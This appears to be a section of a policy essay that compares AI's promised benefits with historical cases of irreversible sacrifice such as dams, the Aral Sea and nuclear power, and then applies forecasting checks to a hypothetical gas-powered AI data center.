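The part of the hypothesis about ability holds only for some recent forecasts. Forecasters were too cautious about mathematics, where people or computers can check the answers, and perhaps about AI research. They were too early about chess and driving, and slightly too early about programming in 2025. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects the newest models to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The record so far mostly supports this view, though after 2026 it would be unwise to assume that those problems will last.

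The other half of the claim has more support. Promises about Watson, driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists all missed their deadlines. But these examples are a biased sample because they are famous failures. The evidence on benefits is also out of date. The Swedish trial published its main results in 2026 but tested AI from 2021 and 2022, so today's models may be doing more good than studies have measured.

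The claim that forecasts of AI abilities are too cautious would be hard to defend if most of those made in 2026 turned out too optimistic. The AI Futures Project has provided a good test, because its forecast will have been too early again if no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed down.

The claim about benefits would be wrong if large gains arrived on schedule. For example, US productivity growth might rise by 1.5 points for several years, with the biggest increases in the industries that use AI most, or trials might show by the dates its backers gave that AI-assisted care prevents deaths. Skeptics' forecasts should be tested too. If AI raises productivity by much more than 0.66% before 2034, Acemoglu underestimated the benefits.

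## What the cases share, where they differ and how to apply them to AI

AI's record is too short to show whether its largest promises will come true. The older technologies have decades of history, so they give a better idea of where such promises go wrong.

| Case | Promise | Result | Permanent loss | Who foresaw the loss? | Who paid? | Would waiting have taught anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
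| Aral Sea irrigation | Double the cotton and rice harvests | Cotton came close, food fell short | Most of the sea and much of the delta forest | Planners foresaw the shrinking, but only a few scientists warned of serious harm | Fishing and delta communities | Yes. Dust storms were visible by 1975, but the expansion continued |
| US nuclear power | At least 825 gigawatts by 2000 | About 98 gigawatts, at high cost | Waste that needs care for millennia, contaminated mining land | Weinberg warned about the long-term care | Customers, investors, taxpayers, people near the mines | Yes. The first plants would have shown the real cost |
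| Germany's reactor closures | Less accident risk and less waste | Less risk, slightly less waste | Deaths from coal smoke, about 1,100 a year by one estimate | Researchers already knew that coal smoke kills | People who breathed the smoke | A little, about how fast wind and solar could grow |
| Project Chariot (refused) | A harbor, later only information | No blast | Very little from refusing | Villagers and some biologists feared harm from the blast | Villagers would have borne nearly all the risk | Yes. Biologists learned how fallout reaches people through caribou |
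| Aswan High Dam | Year-round water, power, protection from flood and drought | Mostly kept | The Nubians' valley, ancient sites, the delta's supply of silt | The government, which had already flooded Nubian land | Nubians and sardine fishermen | Little about the water, more about resettlement |
| Large dams as a group | Typically $1.40 of benefits per $1 of cost | Near break-even for a typical dam, with a few huge successes and failures | Homes and land of 40 to 80 million people | Planners, but they undercounted the people | Displaced people and taxpayers | Yes, from earlier dams and ground surveys |
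| AI, so far | Cures, lower emissions, faster growth | Rapid progress in ability, few proven benefits | Carbon emissions now, perhaps livelihoods, political power or human survival later | Many researchers and some company leaders | People near power plants now, possibly everyone later | Yes for some harms, but others appear only after wide use |

Planners overstated the benefits far less for familiar technologies than for a new one. Engineers already understood irrigation and dams, and both the Soviet cotton program and the Aswan High Dam came close to their main promises. Nuclear power was new, and forecasts for it were far too high. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but the difference is unsurprising because forecasters of a new technology have no completed projects to consult.

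Officials made a different kind of mistake about losses. They usually knew about the most obvious loss, such as a smaller sea or a flooded valley, but missed or ignored the harm that followed from it, such as salt dust on the fields or the hardship of farmers resettled in badly built houses far from their river. Much of this harm had no price, and the people who suffered it had little power to make officials count it. People can also overestimate losses, as critics of the Aswan High Dam did when they predicted serious damage that never happened.

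These two errors need different remedies. A forecaster can correct an inflated estimate of the benefit by checking the results of similar projects. Correcting an underestimated loss usually requires measuring it directly, as the biologists did at Cape Thompson. The Aral Sea case shows that an accurate forecast of the benefit is no evidence that the sacrifice was worthwhile.

Every project that went ahead left some people with heavy losses and little of the gain. That is partly because this report covers only cases of sacrifice, so the pattern is not evidence about technology in general. Aswan is more informative, because the dam earned enough to compensate the Nubians and the government still treated them badly. People who expect AI to create enough wealth for everyone therefore need a separate reason to think that its owners or governments will share it.

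In nearly every case, people could have learned something by waiting, but that possibility rarely changed the plan. Only Chariot's backers gave up after new evidence came in, and public opposition was part of the reason.

### The trouble with famous cases

People remember disasters better than ordinary projects. Suppose a country completes 100 large projects and 20 are disasters. If historians write about 80% of the disasters and 10% of the rest, their readers learn of 16 disasters and 8 other projects. Two-thirds of the projects they know about are disasters, although the true share is one-fifth.

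The Aral Sea is an obvious choice for a comparison like this because it is infamous. The Netherlands also gave up an inland sea, the Zuiderzee, but few people outside the country think of that as a tragedy, and someone who knew only that case would think giving up a sea was a good idea. In 1932 Dutch engineers closed off the Zuiderzee, a saltwater inlet, with a 32-kilometer dam. This destroyed the saltwater fishery, as expected, and the government had passed a law in 1925 to support the fishermen. In return the country got protection from storm floods and, over the following decades, about 1,650 square kilometers of new land.

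Adding Aswan and Chariot makes the set of cases less biased, but it is still not a random sample. The cases can show how a promise fails and what a fair comparison has to count. The samples of dams are better for estimating how often promises fail, though they also leave out promising projects that governments refused.

### Hirschman's defense of ignorance

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project's difficulty could be a good thing. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), a study of 11 projects, he proposed the principle of the Hiding Hand, which holds that people underestimate both how hard a project will be and how well they can solve problems. If they saw only the difficulties clearly, they would never start. Because they underestimate both, they start, run into trouble and invent a way out.

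One of his main examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners intended to use nearby bamboo forests, but soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers brought in bamboo from elsewhere, imported pulp, used lumber and looked into faster-growing species. The mill survived, but at a higher cost than planned (Flyvbjerg, *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, 2016).

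Hirschman's idea is convenient for promoters. Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who wrote after a $300 million overrun on a transit terminal that "the first budget is really just a down payment" and that nobody would approve anything if they knew the real cost. Andy Kamarck, who headed the World Bank's economics department, had a more serious reason to like the idea. He told Hirschman that much of the world's existing development would never have happened if planners had used modern methods of appraisal.

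Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the principle on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs do. They measured costs by construction spending and benefits by use in the first year, such as traffic on a road or power from a dam:

| | Actual cost divided by forecast | Actual benefit divided by forecast | Benefit-cost ratio overstated by about | Projects that fit Hirschman's pattern |
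| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 120% | 18% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 45% | 26% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 112% | 17% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 29% | 25% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 54% | 22% |

The third column of numbers is a rough calculation from the two averages before it. The last column covers only the 327 projects for which Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both costs and benefits. The figures for dams appear to come from nearly the same dams that Ansar and colleagues studied, so they are not new evidence. Except for rail, the benefits came much closer to the forecast than the costs did.

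Some projects did fit Hirschman's description. Denmark's Great Belt toll bridge had costs 45% higher and benefits 90% higher than planned. A light-rail line near Karlsruhe in Germany went 78% over budget and exceeded its expected benefits by 158%. But Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found about three and a half times as many projects that did not fit.

Hirschman also expected planners to learn from their difficulties and judge later projects better. Across 1,271 projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no significant change in cost overruns. In the 625 with data on benefits, shortfalls got worse by about half a percent a year.

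But a project can fail their test and still be well worth building. To pass, its benefits must exceed their forecast by more than its costs do, which happens only when the final benefit-cost ratio is better than planners forecast. The 58 World Bank dams that Awojobi and Jenkins studied would fail as a group because their ratio fell below the forecast, yet together they were worth more than they cost. The test therefore refutes the claim that planners' mistakes usually cancel out, but it doesn't show how many good projects would never have started if planners had known the true cost.

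First-year benefits are also a poor measure for some projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reply that projects with a weak first year tend to stay weak. That is probably true of toll roads, but the Aswan High Dam's first-year benefits would not have included its value during the droughts of the 1980s.

Three critics replied in *World Development*. Philipp Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, argued that large-sample statistics are the wrong way to judge a qualitative insight. Graham Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, conceded that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but thought Flyvbjerg had dismissed it too quickly. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, answered that Hirschman had said people "typically" behave this way, which is a claim about frequency. That answer seems right, because a general claim about projects needs evidence from more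 than 11 of them.

In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Lavagnon Ika (2018) studied 161 projects funded by the World Bank and found that Hirschman's pattern prevailed. According to Flyvbjerg, Ika found the planning fallacy in only 3% of them and Hirschman's pattern about four times as often. That would be about 12%, so most of the projects fitted neither description. The results are also much weaker evidence than construction accounts, because they came from project supervisors who each rated a project from memory on a seven-point scale. Ika counted the top four points as success, so supervisors who answered at random would have reported success 57% of the time.

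Ika's stronger objection was that Flyvbjerg had left out unintended effects and the costs and benefits over a project's whole life. Flyvbjerg replied by citing a review of transport projects by the economist Roger Vickerman, which found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10% to 20%. Adding 20% to the average benefit in the table would raise the final benefit-cost ratio from 65% of the forecast to 78%, still well below it. The test counted construction costs but left out wider losses such as drowned villages and salt storms, so including all effects could also make the record look worse.

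Both patterns clearly occur. *Abolish, Accept, Apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) reviews a later debate in which this view also appears. The main question for an irreversible sacrifice is which difficulties people can solve after they have begun. At Aswan, drugs and clean water greatly reduced the disease that irrigation spread, and drains dealt with much of the salt. Hirschman's faith in invention was reasonable for problems like those, but no invention will give the Nubians their old valley back. If people begin without knowing about an irreversible loss, they lose the chance to refuse it, whereas not knowing about a repairable problem may do little harm.

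### Objections that better forecasts would not answer

Some critics object to trading a certain loss for an uncertain gain even when the forecast is sound. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin blamed the worst crimes of the 20th century on the belief that people could reach a perfect society. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994), he argued that anyone who truly believes this must think "no price can be too high" to get there.

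A calculation shows how this can happen without fanaticism. In Bostrom's model of superintelligence, success gives each of 8.2 billion people about 1,360 extra years of life. Raising the chance of success by one in a million is then worth about 11 million years of life, roughly what 280,000 people would lose if each died 40 years early. Bostrom does not propose sacrificing people for such a gain, but anyone who only compares totals would have to accept that sacrifice. By that reasoning, even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit outweighs any loss that people would normally consider.

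Berlin took much of this argument from the 19th-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen. *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes Herzen's remark that "a goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception". Herzen wanted nearer goals, such as the laborer's wage. Aswan's promise of summer water meets that standard, but "fixing the climate" at some unstated time does not.

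The sociologist Peter Berger made a similar case about economic development in *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974). He thought both capitalist and socialist planners had asked poor people to give up their labor, and sometimes their lives, for a future the planners could not guarantee. Because policymakers always act on incomplete knowledge, he wanted them to be very wary of policies that would do people great harm.

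The best answer to Berlin and Berger is that inaction also harms people. A patient who dies before a cure arrives has lost as much as someone who dies in an accident. Their objection to accepting certain losses for an uncertain benefit also does not always favor refusing a technology. When Germany closed its nuclear reactors, the deaths from coal smoke were close to certain and the benefit was a lower chance of an accident, so their reasoning counts against the closures.

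Berlin thought people could not avoid such choices. The Isaiah Berlin Legacy Project's *Isaiah Berlin, Alexander Herzen, and the Pursuit of the Ideal* quotes his 1988 address: "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." He recommended compromise between values and accepted that sacrifices for short-term goals might be justified in desperate enough situations.

Berlin's and Berger's arguments work better as limits on comparing total benefits and losses than as a ban on sacrifice. They are good reasons not to let a vast, distant benefit outweigh everything else, and to ask for the consent of the people who are certain to lose. They apply less strongly to a gas plant than to the political terror Berlin had in mind, because a government can still protect or compensate the plant's neighbors.

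### How AI differs from a dam

Planners can list nearly everything a dam will do, but customers keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI model. The same model can help a radiologist, an oil company and a hacker, and its total benefit and total harm may both exceed any forecast. A promise about "AI" therefore covers uses with very different evidence behind them. AI-supported breast screening has evidence from a large randomized trial, while an AI-designed battery that replaces fossil fuels is still a hope.

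AI also changes much faster, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed. People can learn more about AI than about a dam by waiting a year, which makes a short delay more valuable. But the speed also makes slow regulation less useful, because a rule that takes three years to write may cover models that nobody uses anymore.

Competition also matters more with AI. Nobody else could have dammed the Nile at Aswan if Egypt had declined, whereas an AI company that holds back may lose its customers to a rival. Most AI investment is private, so shareholders bear more of the financial risk than taxpayers did with dams. Private funding doesn't make the forecasts reliable, though. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) described the records of both the private and public sectors on large infrastructure as dismal.

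Overbuilding data centers may waste less of the investment than overbuilding reactors did, because companies can reuse more of what they built if a promise about AI fails. A half-finished reactor is worth very little, but a company can switch its chips from chatbots to protein research or rent them to someone else. Chips also go out of date within several years, so the money in them is not committed for long. However, a gas plant built to power a data center lasts for decades, and its carbon dioxide warms the planet for much longer. Governments can therefore be stricter about gas plants than about chips.

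The largest difference between these cases and AI is the worst possible loss. The deadliest dam failure, at Banqiao in China in 1975, killed at least 26,000 people, and by some estimates more than 170,000. Many AI researchers and some company leaders think that AI could kill everyone. No reference class can include a loss like that, because nobody would be left to record it. Years of safe use are also weak evidence that a technology is safe, since one with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without one.

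The record of dams is therefore a reasonable guide to AI's construction costs, its power plants and the neighbors it displaces, but a very poor guide to the risk of extinction. Estimates of that risk have to come from testing AI systems and studying how they work, and the estimates could be far too high or far too low.

### Checks for a promise

For losses on a more ordinary scale, the cases suggest these checks:

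1. Write down the promise as an amount with a date, and keep the original. Flyvbjerg describes how the organizers of the 2012 London Olympics turned a large cost overrun into a small underrun by changing the budget they measured against.
2. Correct the benefit with the results of similar projects. If there are none, halve it, delay it by several years and see whether the decision changes.
3. Subtract every benefit that people could get without the sacrifice.
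4. Have someone who does not profit from the project estimate the loss, including the parts without a price.
5. Find out who will pay, whether they agree and how they will share in the benefit. Put the money aside before construction starts.
6. Look for a smaller or reversible version. Decide in advance what result would stop the project and who has the power to stop it.
7. Give forecasters a reason to be accurate. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein suggest rewarding those who get their forecasts right and penalizing those who don't.
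8. Put a refusal through the same checks.

These checks would not stop every large project. At Aswan, half of the lower estimate of the dam's yearly benefit is still about three times its yearly construction cost, so the dam would easily pass the second check, though it would fail the fifth. Passing the second check is no guarantee when a technology is new, because halving the nuclear forecasts would have been far too small a correction.

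### A gas-powered data center

Suppose a company wants to build a 1-gigawatt data center with its own gas plant, and says that AI running there will prevent more carbon dioxide emissions than the plant produces. The size and fuel are typical of current proposals.

If the plant runs at 90% of its capacity, it produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9). At 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits 3.15 million tons a year and about 79 million tons in 25 years. The company promises savings of 5 million tons a year, starting after the fifth year. Over the remaining 20 years, the promised savings total 100 million tons, about 21 million more than the plant emits in all 25.

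The company has stated an amount and a date, so it passes the first check. Nobody has a good record of how much such savings fall short, so the second check is to halve them and delay them by five years:

| Million tons over 25 years | Savings | Emissions | Net saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As promised | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| Half the savings, on time | 50 | 79 | −29 |
| Full savings, five years late | 75 | 79 | −4 |
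| Half the savings, five years late | 37.5 | 79 | −41 |

A five-year delay would turn the gain into a small loss, even if all the promised savings then arrived. Half is an illustrative figure, not a forecast, and the real savings could be larger. But to break even, the company needs at least 79% of its promised savings to arrive on time, and few promises about AI's benefits have been that accurate.

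The third check, which is how much of the savings depends on this particular plant, weakens the company's case even more. Joshi found that nearly all the published claims about AI and emissions concerned small, specialized systems, which other data centers could run with little extra power. If only a fifth of the savings depend on the new center, then on the company's own forecast it saves 20 million tons and emits 79 million. If those savings are also halved and delayed by five years, it saves 7.5 million tons and emits about 71 million more than it saves. A regulator can apply this check without knowing anything about the future of AI. The company should be able to name each use and explain why it can't run elsewhere.

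The plant's neighbors will breathe its exhaust, and lower emissions from a factory in another country won't clean their air. An independent estimate of the pollution would show how much harm the plant is likely to do them, and the company could reduce it with better filters or a different site. If it still wants to build there, it should pay the residents from the start, because nothing at Aswan suggests that they can rely on getting a share later.

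A shorter permit would make the decision easier to reverse. Suppose, generously, that all the savings depend on this plant, and that they are equally likely to arrive as promised or never to arrive. A 25-year permit then leads to a gain of 21 million tons if they arrive and a loss of 79 million if they don't, an average loss of 29 million. If the permit instead expires after seven years unless the savings have appeared, the loss from failure is only 22 million tons, and the average loss falls to less than 1 million. The company could still run the center afterward on cleaner power, and it could lease the turbines and return them. But a shorter permit doesn't help if the government will renew it whatever happens.

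The company could also guarantee its forecast. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each ton of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. If the company agreed to pay that much for every ton of promised savings it failed to deliver, a shortfall of 62.5 million tons would cost it about $12 billion. A company that believed its forecast would expect to pay nothing, so refusing to guarantee even part of the amount would be some evidence that it doubts the forecast.

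### Checking the refusal

So far the center looks like a bad bet for the climate. Refusing it could still do more harm than approving it.

The company might build the same center elsewhere. On a grid that runs on coal, at roughly 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour, the center would cause about 177 million tons of emissions instead of 79 million. If the center saves 7.5 million tons wherever it is, and a refusal leads either to a move to the coal grid or to no center at all, refusing lowers expected emissions only if the chance of that move is below about 42%. If the company would move to a place with clean power instead, refusing removes nearly all the emissions. A government therefore needs evidence about where the company would go, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate the threat to leave.

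The center may also do valuable work unrelated to the climate. At $190 a ton, the net loss of 71 million tons amounts to about $13.5 billion, or $540 million a year. A data center of this size costs tens of billions of dollars, and its customers could plausibly gain more than $540 million a year from it. If some of them are developing medicines, a refusal could lead to deaths. These benefits need the same checks as the climate claim, since other centers could do some of the work and some of the medicines will fail. If the climate claim fails, the center may still be worthwhile, but the company needs a different justification for it.

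Predictions about the cost of a refusal or a strict rule can also be wrong. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that companies facing a new regulation sometimes find a cheaper way to comply than anyone expected, which is close to Hirschman's idea. They add that US regulators' forecasts of costs and benefits are often wrong but show no systematic bias in the small samples researchers have studied. So if a company warns that a clean-power requirement would make its center impossible, the warning is worth checking against what similar rules have cost.

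Besides approving the gas plant or rejecting the data center, the government could require clean power. Suppose clean power costs $30 more per megawatt-hour and delays the opening by two years. Over 25 years it would cost about $6 billion more than gas and avoid about $15 billion of climate damage, a net gain of about $9 billion before counting the delay. Waiting is therefore better unless each year of delay loses more than about $4.5 billion of the center's other benefits. If the company can show that it does, the government could let the center run on gas for the first two years and charge the company for the climate damage, which would be about $600 million a year at $190 a ton.
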